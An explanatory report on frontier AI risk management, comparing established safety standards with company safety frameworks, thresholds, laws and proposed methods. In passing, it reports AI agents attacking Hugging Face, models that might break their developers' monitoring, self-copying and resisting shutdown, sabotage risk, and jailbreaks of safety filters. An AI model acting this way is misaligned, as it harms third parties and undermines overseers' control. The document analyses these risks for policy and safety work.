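# Why frontier AI has no standard risk management practice, and the attempts to build one

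## What risk management is and what frontier AI lacks

Risk management means finding out what harm a product or activity could cause, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, deciding how much of it to accept, and reducing the rest. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine each have an agreed practice for doing this. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have no agreed practice, and each defines dangerous abilities, tests for them and chooses safeguards in its own way.

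In aviation, by comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes. The FAA also publishes ways for aircraft makers to prove that a design meets this limit. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988, covers how to sort failures by severity, how deeply to analyse each class and how to calculate an average probability per flight-hour. These methods are "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance, and the FAA will consider others that a maker proposes.

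A company preparing to release a frontier model decides for itself which abilities count as dangerous, what threshold to set for them, which test shows that the model falls below the threshold, and what to do if it doesn't. Some companies won't release a model that crosses the threshold. Others define a series of levels, with stricter safeguards at each one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this variety makes it hard for regulators, and for businesses that build on these models, to understand the risks or the choices a developer has made.

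### The five steps, carried through with a lawn mower

Risk management standards differ in their details, but most contain the same five steps: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In 1979 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued a safety rule for a simple product, the walk-behind power lawn mower, that shows how these steps fit together. The CPSC's *Findings* (2013), a section of the rule cited here from the 2013 edition of the federal code, explains the reasoning behind it. The Commission did not use the five headings, but its work fits them fairly well.

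**Planning** fixes the scope, the objective and the criteria for judging risk. The Commission limited its rule to walk-behind mowers and excluded the largest machines. The CPSC's *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers*, which announced the rule, gave the objective of cutting the 77,000 blade injuries a year by 75 percent. The criterion came from American consumer law, which required the Commission to find an "unreasonable risk of injury" and weigh the injuries against the rule's effect on the price, usefulness and availability of mowers. Such a criterion expresses a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that an organisation or a society will accept, stated in advance. A tolerance can be a number, as in aviation, or a balancing test, as it was here.

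**Identification** means listing what could go wrong. A risk source is anything that can give rise to harm, alone or in combination. A hazard is a risk source that is harmful in itself, such as the spinning blade. An engine that is a nuisance to restart is harmless in itself, but it is still a risk source because people are tempted to disable any device that stops the engine whenever they let go of the handle. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, such as a hand or foot meeting the blade. According to the Commission, people either touched the blade by accident while near the mower or reached in to do some task, mistakenly believing the blade would miss them. A consequence is what follows from the event, such as a cut or an amputation. A control is any measure that maintains or changes the risk, such as the warning labels that nearly all mowers already carried in 1979.

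**Analysis** estimates the level of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The Commission had data on actual mower injuries. Its yearly estimates included 7,300 finger amputations, 2,600 toe amputations, 11,450 fractures and 51,400 lacerations, at a cost of $253 million, excluding pain and suffering.

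**Evaluation** compares that estimate with the criteria. The Commission did this with particular safeguards in mind, because its legal test required it to compare costs and benefits. Shielding the operator's feet would cost buyers about $22 million a year and save about $46 million in injury costs. Making the blade stop quickly would cost about $167 million and save about $165 million. The second requirement roughly broke even financially, so the case for it presumably depended on pain and suffering, which these figures left out. The Commission judged the risk unreasonable and issued the rule.

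**Mitigation** reduces the risk until it is acceptable. ISO/IEC rank the options in a fixed order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because built-in protection tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For a lawn mower, an inherently safe design would be a blade that could not injure anyone. The Commission considered a "blade harmless" test but rejected it, along with several other alternatives, as either unfeasible or less effective, and settled on guards and information. According to the CPSC's *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205*, the blade must stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the controls, the body of the mower must keep the operator's foot away from the blade, and a label must warn of the danger. Mowers that stop the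 blade by stopping the engine also need a powered restart, so that nobody has a motive to bypass the control.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. The Commission expected its rule to prevent or lessen about 60,000 injuries a year, leaving some 17,000. Injuries did continue, and the CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers* reports that emergency rooms treated an average of 35,000 people a year for walk-behind mower injuries from 2013 to 2015. That figure doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because it isn't limited to injuries from contact with the blade. Because some risk remains after mitigation, the five steps form a loop. After each round, someone has to estimate the risk again and decide whether it is now tolerable. ISO/IEC add that the tolerable level itself needs review when better technology becomes affordable.

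Few of the advantages the Commission had with mowers apply to frontier AI. Mowers did one job, their hazard was visible, people had already reported injuries, and mowers that could pass the new tests were on sale.

### What the existing standards contain

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, is the most general of the documents a developer might turn to. It offers principles, a framework and a process for any organisation. ISO confirmed it in 2023 and now lists it for revision. It contains no requirements, and no organisation can get certified to it, though BSI, the British standards body, notes that people sometimes mistake it for a management system standard. A frontier AI company could therefore follow ISO 31000 and still choose its own targets and tests.

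The 2014 guide on safety aspects, known as Guide 51, has a narrower purpose. It is for people who draft safety standards for particular products, and it covers harm to people, property and the environment. ISO 31000, by contrast, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The difference matters for AI because a company can manage the risks to its own objectives very well while its product endangers strangers. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of their steps from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 on content because it focuses on protecting people.

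Three further documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds guidance on AI in places. For some principles, the entry reads only "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." The additions include lists of AI-related objectives and risk sources, and advice on consulting the people a system affects. ISO/IEC 23894 also warns that the two meanings of "risk" often cause confusion. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, covers how an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation identifies its role in relation to an AI system (provider, producer or customer, for example) and sets objectives, which range from accountability to having enough staff with AI expertise.

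The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, has organisations record why they are building a system, what it requires, who has a stake in it, and which features of its setting matter. NIST supplements the framework with profiles for particular uses. In 2024 it added one for generative AI, which covers tests of a model's abilities, outside assessment under stated conditions, and monitoring after release.

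### Why they fit general-purpose systems badly

Most of this guidance was developed with narrow AI in mind, meaning systems built for one task, such as screening loan applications. For frontier AI, the difficulty begins near the start of the Guide 51 procedure. An assessor first identifies a product's likely users, then its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then its hazards. Every later step depends on these findings.

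These questions are hard to answer for a general-purpose model. The same model may draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. What it can do also depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build on it. Guide 51 partly addresses this by covering misuse as well as intended use, but it defines foreseeable misuse as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour" and points drafters to the collective experience of users. Millions of people had used lawn mowers before 1979. A new model has no comparable record, and some of the people who misuse it will look for uses that nobody has predicted. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks for anticipating misuse of these systems remain immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

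The roles in ISO/IEC 42001 are also hard to separate in practice. Microsoft and Google each produce AI systems and provide them to others, and a customer who fine-tunes a model, which means training it further for its own purpose, becomes something like a producer. There is no standard method for listing which of these companies depend on which others, so nobody may be responsible for a risk that arises where two companies' work meets. Sorting AI by sector or level of risk is similarly difficult, because a general-purpose model belongs in many categories at once.

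Timing also makes existing frameworks harder to apply. Organizations using them set scope and objectives early and can revise them later, but a frontier developer may not know enough to set them at that point, and updates can change the system afterwards. Many AI safeguards also have little or no record of use in real conditions. A developer therefore cannot state their reliability as confidently as an engineer can for a pressure valve, because engineers have long experience of how such valves fail.

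The existing standards are still of some use, because a developer that worked through ISO/IEC 23894 would have to write down its risk sources and criteria. But the standards do not establish shared sources or criteria for all developers. Under Guide 51, the people who write the standard for each product decide the tolerable level of risk, and no such standard yet covers frontier models.

### Thirty-nine open problems

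In February 2026, Ziosi and 28 colleagues from universities, policy institutes and AI safety organisations published a review of these difficulties. They divided each of the five steps into smaller tasks. For each task, they reviewed the literature, described what established risk management involves and what AI developers currently do, and listed the open problems. They labelled each problem by type and listed who is best placed to work on it. They propose no solutions, leave out record-keeping, communication and the security of the models, and do not claim that their list is complete.

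The labels mark three ways in which a practice can be missing:

- **No scientific consensus.** Researchers disagree or do not know. Outside testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, for instance, but deeper access could expose a developer's secrets or help someone misuse the model. Nobody has settled how much access is enough, or how to grant it safely.
- **Conflict with established risk management.** AI developers have a practice, but it departs from what other industries do. Safety-critical industries state acceptable risk in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Frontier developers mostly state it as a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards, and a model's ability is only a stand-in for the harm it may do.
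- **Poor implementation despite consensus.** The principle is accepted and the practice lags. Recent regulatory guidance treats a system's affordances, such as its tools, permissions and internet access, as sources of risk. Company frameworks concentrate on what a model is able to do and, to a lesser degree, on what it tends to do, and give less systematic attention to its setting.

Counting the problems by step and type shows which steps each type occurs in. The count omits one problem, about foreseeing consequences early in a system's life, because its type is unclear.

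| Step | No consensus | Conflict with established practice | Poor implementation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 12 |

Unsettled science accounts for only 8 of the 38 problems, and 5 of those are in analysis, the step where developers have to measure things. None are in planning or evaluation, where someone has to set an acceptable level of risk and then stick to it. If the labels are right, better research would help with measurement but leave most of the gap open.

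The review's labels are matters of judgement, and at least one looks doubtful. Many developers report marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, but that baseline may be human performance, an earlier model of their own or a competitor's model. The review classes this as poor implementation, a category for matters on which people already agree, even though its own text describes the lack of a shared baseline. A low count of problems also doesn't necessarily mean that a step is in good order. As the review notes, it may mean that nobody yet understands the area well enough to state its problems. Some of the people who wrote the review, including Malcolm Murray and Anna Wisakanto, have also published risk-modelling methods that it discusses, so the group is not neutral on whether AI should move towards established practice.

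Opinion divides on that last question. Some would first set capability thresholds and tie safeguards or a halt to each. Others want AI developers to adopt the methods of nuclear power and aviation, including explicit models of how harm comes about and a stated risk tolerance. Advocates of safety cases would have each developer argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Sceptics doubt that standard methods can work for frontier AI at all. The underlying disagreements are about whether anyone can identify the risks in advance, whether capability tests show how dangerous a system is, and whether numerical risk estimates mean anything. They are also about how far to trust safeguards, who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and who should write a standard and when.

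## The view that thresholds on capabilities should come first

The companies that build frontier models mostly tie their safeguards to what a model can do. They reason that nobody can say how likely someone is to use a chatbot to make a biological weapon, because that depends on how many people want to, how skilled they are and how well others could stop them. But a developer can test before release whether a model would help. The number of would-be attackers hardly matters if it wouldn't. If it would, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back.

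Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on this inference. The company treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable, reasoning that such a model should lack the abilities a severe harm would require. Capability thresholds also let a developer act before anyone is harmed. The lawn mower commission could count injuries before it acted, but a developer that waited for comparable figures on engineered pandemics would act far too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly says that, for new kinds of severe risk, a developer may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

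Capability thresholds also have practical appeal. Developers don't have to take expensive precautions with weak models. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect them in twenty years can accept the same rule, since it requires no extra precautions until a model has the dangerous capability. And a company that writes down its threshold early will find it harder to explain away later, when it has a finished model ready to release.

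The inference is only as reliable as the tests and the list of abilities tested. It also depends on predicting harm more than its defenders tend to admit, because the developer has to judge how much damage an ability would lead to before deciding where to set the threshold. The developer makes that prediction when it writes the framework and doesn't have to repeat it for every model. This saves work, but if the prediction is wrong, the error affects every later verdict.

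### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, according to the version list in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. People now call these documents frontier safety frameworks. Each is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

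Governments then asked other companies to do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and allowed each company to define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which it is used, and most companies chose capabilities.

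By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve cover accountability and how the company will update its policy, and nine cover how often the company will test. Only eight give conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. Seven cover elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Without elicitation, a result below the threshold is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. Six of the original Seoul signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Samsung, are not among the twelve.

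### From a domain to a decision

A developer that follows one of these frameworks chooses a domain, describes a threat, defines a threshold, tests a model and then applies safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI took a model called Astra through all of these steps for cybersecurity in 2026.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
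- **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools available in 2021 and without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

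Three domains meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Others fall short and go on a list for further research, including nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and handles it through usage rules and investigations, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. The measurability criterion is the most worrying, because a danger that nobody knows how to test for can be just as real. The choice of domains also varies by company, so a model can be tested for a danger at one company that it would never be tested for at another. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, and none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

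The next step is to define the threat. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them, which it calls a critical capability level. OpenAI's main concern in cybersecurity is that models would automate attacks and upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. It also fears that a model able to act on its own for long periods could break the company's monitoring, and with it the means of controlling every other risk.

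OpenAI sets two thresholds in each domain. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm," and a model that has them needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical capabilities open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent," and a model that has them needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a stated goal.

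Developers test models before release, and test new versions whenever capabilities have grown enough to matter. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level, and tries to test the model with the tools and computing power that outside users would later give it. OpenAI tested Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it had already tightened its controls by then. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. If tests are uncertain, a threshold has to trigger tighter controls when the developer cannot rule the level out, before further tests confirm it.

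The last step is to decide what to do. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees both. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, had objected that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI was still developing much of that response when Astra arrived.

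OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet the new rules, although some training and evaluation continued.

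Supporters of thresholds can cite this as a case where a finding about capability led a company to accept real delay. But OpenAI also gave a second reason for its actions, a July incident in which its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It is hard to say how much the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

OpenAI's framework is still version 2 (April 2025), as far as its public documents show. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and its practice has since gone beyond the written version. By the time *Managing frontier AI risk* was published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. It was also training frontier models without live internet access and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for more safety work.

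Google DeepMind decides in a similar way. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff estimate the residual risk, write a safety case and submit both for internal approval. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe and call for lighter treatment. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that addition but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

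### Three companies on chemical and biological weapons

All three companies have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the wording of these thresholds can be compared directly. Each threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm compared with not having the model.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has one threshold for known weapons, CB-1, and another for new ones, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing new weapons now requires. Google DeepMind's critical level is "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale."

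| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help achieves | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new biological one with no human involved | Not stated |
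| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse, without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | A material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
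| Google DeepMind, critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |

Suppose a model can reliably help a chemistry graduate make and release a known poison that would kill about sixty people, but can do nothing worse. It seems to meet OpenAI's High threshold as worded, because the graduate has created a known chemical threat. It probably falls short of Anthropic's CB-1, because sixty deaths are not what the company means by catastrophic damage. It might reach Google DeepMind's tracked level but not its critical one. The same test results could therefore lead to three different verdicts. OpenAI's staff might reply that their framework covers only harms to thousands of people, and that the threshold should be read in that light. They would then agree with Anthropic, but the threshold's wording doesn't require this reading.

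A model could help people make a far more lethal weapon but be useless for releasing it. It would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires help with both making and releasing the weapon, whereas OpenAI's requires only help with making it.

The differences are larger at the upper end. A model that does the work of a rare specialist for a well-funded team would meet CB-2, and very likely OpenAI's Critical level too. Google DeepMind has no chemical or biological threshold written for well-funded teams, so whether the model met its threshold would depend on what counts as "medium" resources. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a chemical or biological weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them.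 It recommends that the whole industry tighten security enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone.

These are interpretations of the wording, and the companies might converge in practice. They might also diverge further, because each designs its own tests and decides what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help. Google DeepMind's wording shows that a capability threshold can depend heavily on prediction, because deciding whether a model adds expected harm at severe scale requires some view of how many people would try to use it and how often they would succeed.

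### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Anthropic's policy used to be an if-then rule. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

The rule became hard to apply as models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that confirming this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like." It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that safety would not rest on those judgements alone.

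Two weeks later the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. A table in the new version lists each threshold with what Anthropic itself plans to do about it and what every developer ought to do. Anthropic separates the two because, it says, the total danger depends on all developers. It no longer promises to pause by itself in every case. The new policy also no longer specifies most tests and safeguards in advance. Under the industry recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" that the harm in question is unlikely, which makes the policy more like a safety case than a checklist.

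Two kinds of document matter most. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments." In February 2026, for instance, it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways round its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system. The result is specific and dated, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

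Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each covers all publicly released models and the riskier internal ones. The report must describe the threats, the evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge it. A trust that helps govern the company can also ask for a review.

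The AI research threshold was the first hard test of the new structure. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. Double the rate means two ordinary years of progress in one. If the effective computing power behind a model, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, grows 9-fold in an ordinary year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate.

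On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A 9 November document on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, gave Anthropic's view that this model had not met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, the company declared the threshold met in a filing with the US financial regulator. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the filing relied on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

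Declaring a threshold early is cautious, and a company that only wanted to avoid trouble would be unlikely to do it. But it doesn't fit well with the original case for thresholds, which was to test for abilities that exist instead of forecasting them. This decision depended on a forecast. Anthropic's most visible restraints that month weren't tied to the threshold in Version 3.4 either. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same announcement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

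The wording of the thresholds also keeps changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the May version rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision is reasonable when knowledge changes this fast, but it makes a claim that a model is below a threshold hard to interpret without the threshold's date.

### How the law defines capability

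Lawmakers need a definition that also covers companies with no framework of their own. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," such as testing the models, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities," which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models." The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users.

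Computing power is easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so it can tell whether the law applies without testing the model for dangerous abilities. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, and it gets cruder with time. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less additional training than before. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is oddly relative. If the best models improve, the bar rises, and a model that drops below it is still just as useful to a poisoner. A company threshold normally specifies a fixed ability in one domain, whatever competitors have built. The Act's definition determines which developers must manage severe risks, while the company's threshold is supposed to determine which safeguards a particular model needs.

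California's law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or serious injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A poison that killed sixty people would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. Anthropic handles the mismatch by using "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its own policy and covering the legal definition in a separate document.

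OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers share the same thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing the next one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported around the start of December 2026 that the company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which it considers the closest thing to an IQ for models. This general measure would be closer to the European definition than to OpenAI's own list of domains. At the first threshold, developers would also have to show that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough, because OpenAI accepts that an intelligence score does not guarantee control.

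## The view that AI should adopt the methods of nuclear power and aviation

A capability threshold specifies when a developer should add safeguards, but not how strong they must be or how much danger may remain afterward. Aviation regulators start by limiting the remaining danger to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that this equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight. They argue that AI developers should adapt the methods that dangerous industries have developed over decades to manage severe risks.

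Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, had already made a more modest case. They looked for techniques that companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They started with the techniques in IEC 31010, an international risk assessment standard, and added others from the literature. They kept techniques that apply to society as well as to a business and can handle rare but extreme events. They dropped those for checking routine human work or hardware reliability, though both might matter more later.

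Ten techniques remained. Scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams and risk taxonomies help a company identify risks. The other seven help it analyse those risks and judge whether they are acceptable.

| Technique | What a company would do | Koessler and Schuett's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal mapping | Draw a map of an issue's causes and consequences, and of how they interact | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collect and combine expert judgements, mostly forecasts | Strongly recommended |
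| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how likely each contributing event is and how the events affect one another | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Draw a risk's causes and consequences, with the controls that prevent it or limit the damage | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Work backwards from an unwanted event to the ways in which controls could fail to stop it | Encouraged |
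| Checklists | Answer standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by their consequences and their likelihood | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett admit that risk managers in other industries would find the list of techniques obvious. They call this a "feature, not a bug", because they wanted to make sure AI companies knew of them. They also say the techniques are not sufficient and companies still need to test models for dangerous capabilities. In a survey they cite, 98 percent of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society agreed that these companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training. This support for assessing risk is weak evidence for any particular technique.

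People who cite nuclear power as a model want to borrow different practices from it. Campos and colleagues favour probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees (what could follow from an initial failure) with fault trees (how a given failure could come about). Koessler and Schuett left both off their list because, on their own, they may be too simple for catastrophes that involve politics and economics as well as technical faults. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for American policy, would have federal agencies define AI hazard levels modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities, each with its own required safeguards. These levels resemble Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels more than a calculation of risk, so defenders of capability thresholds can also find some support in nuclear practice.

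### The SaferAI framework

Campos and most of his colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates AI companies' risk management. They noticed that company frameworks generally ignore the risk management literature and depart from it without a clear reason. They are especially worried by the lack of a stated risk tolerance. If a company never says how much risk is too much, the risk can rise a little with each model while the safeguards fall further behind, without the company breaking any of its own rules.

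Their procedure has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. To identify risks, the developer starts with published lists and leaves a risk out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Testers also look for unlisted risks. The developer then writes risk models for the most severe and probable harms, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI model's abilities or tendencies could lead to each harm. One step might be that criminals use the AI model to find flaws in a company's software.

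Analysis and evaluation depend on two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often users get around them by jailbreaking the model. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, and must use the risk model to show that each pair keeps the risk within the tolerance. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the paired one.

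### From a risk tolerance to a required safeguard

Campos and colleagues illustrate this chain with a fictional rule for cybersecurity. The tolerance is a less than 1 percent chance per year that the model causes more than $500 million in economic damage. The risk indicator is the model's score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the threshold is 60 percent. A model that reaches this score needs security level 3 on the research organisation RAND's scale of how hard it is for different attackers to steal a model.

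They don't give the calculation that would connect these three figures, but invented numbers can show how it might work. Suppose that, at security level 2, thieves have a 15 percent chance each year of stealing the model, and that thieves who steal a model with a Cybench score of 60 percent have a 10 percent chance of causing more than $500 million in damage with it. The yearly risk is then 15% × 10% = 1.5%, which is over the limit. If level 3 cuts the chance of theft to 6 percent, the risk falls to 0.6 percent and the company may go ahead.

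Now suppose the company trains a better model, and thieves who stole it would have a 25 percent chance of doing that much damage. At level 3 the risk is 6% × 25% = 1.5%, so the company would have to get the chance of theft below 4 percent. If it couldn't, Campos and colleagues would require it to pause development until it could.

Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk indicator and control indicator) determine the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice the safeguards tend to be fixed and developers can mainly vary the model's capabilities. If the chance of theft is 6 percent a year, the company would have to stop improving its models once thieves would have about a 17 percent chance of success (1% ÷ 6%).

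Experts would link test scores to real attacks. In a Delphi survey, they might identify the tasks a model would have to be able to do to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A test built from those tasks would relate a model's abilities to a specific real-world risk, which ordinary benchmarks don't do.

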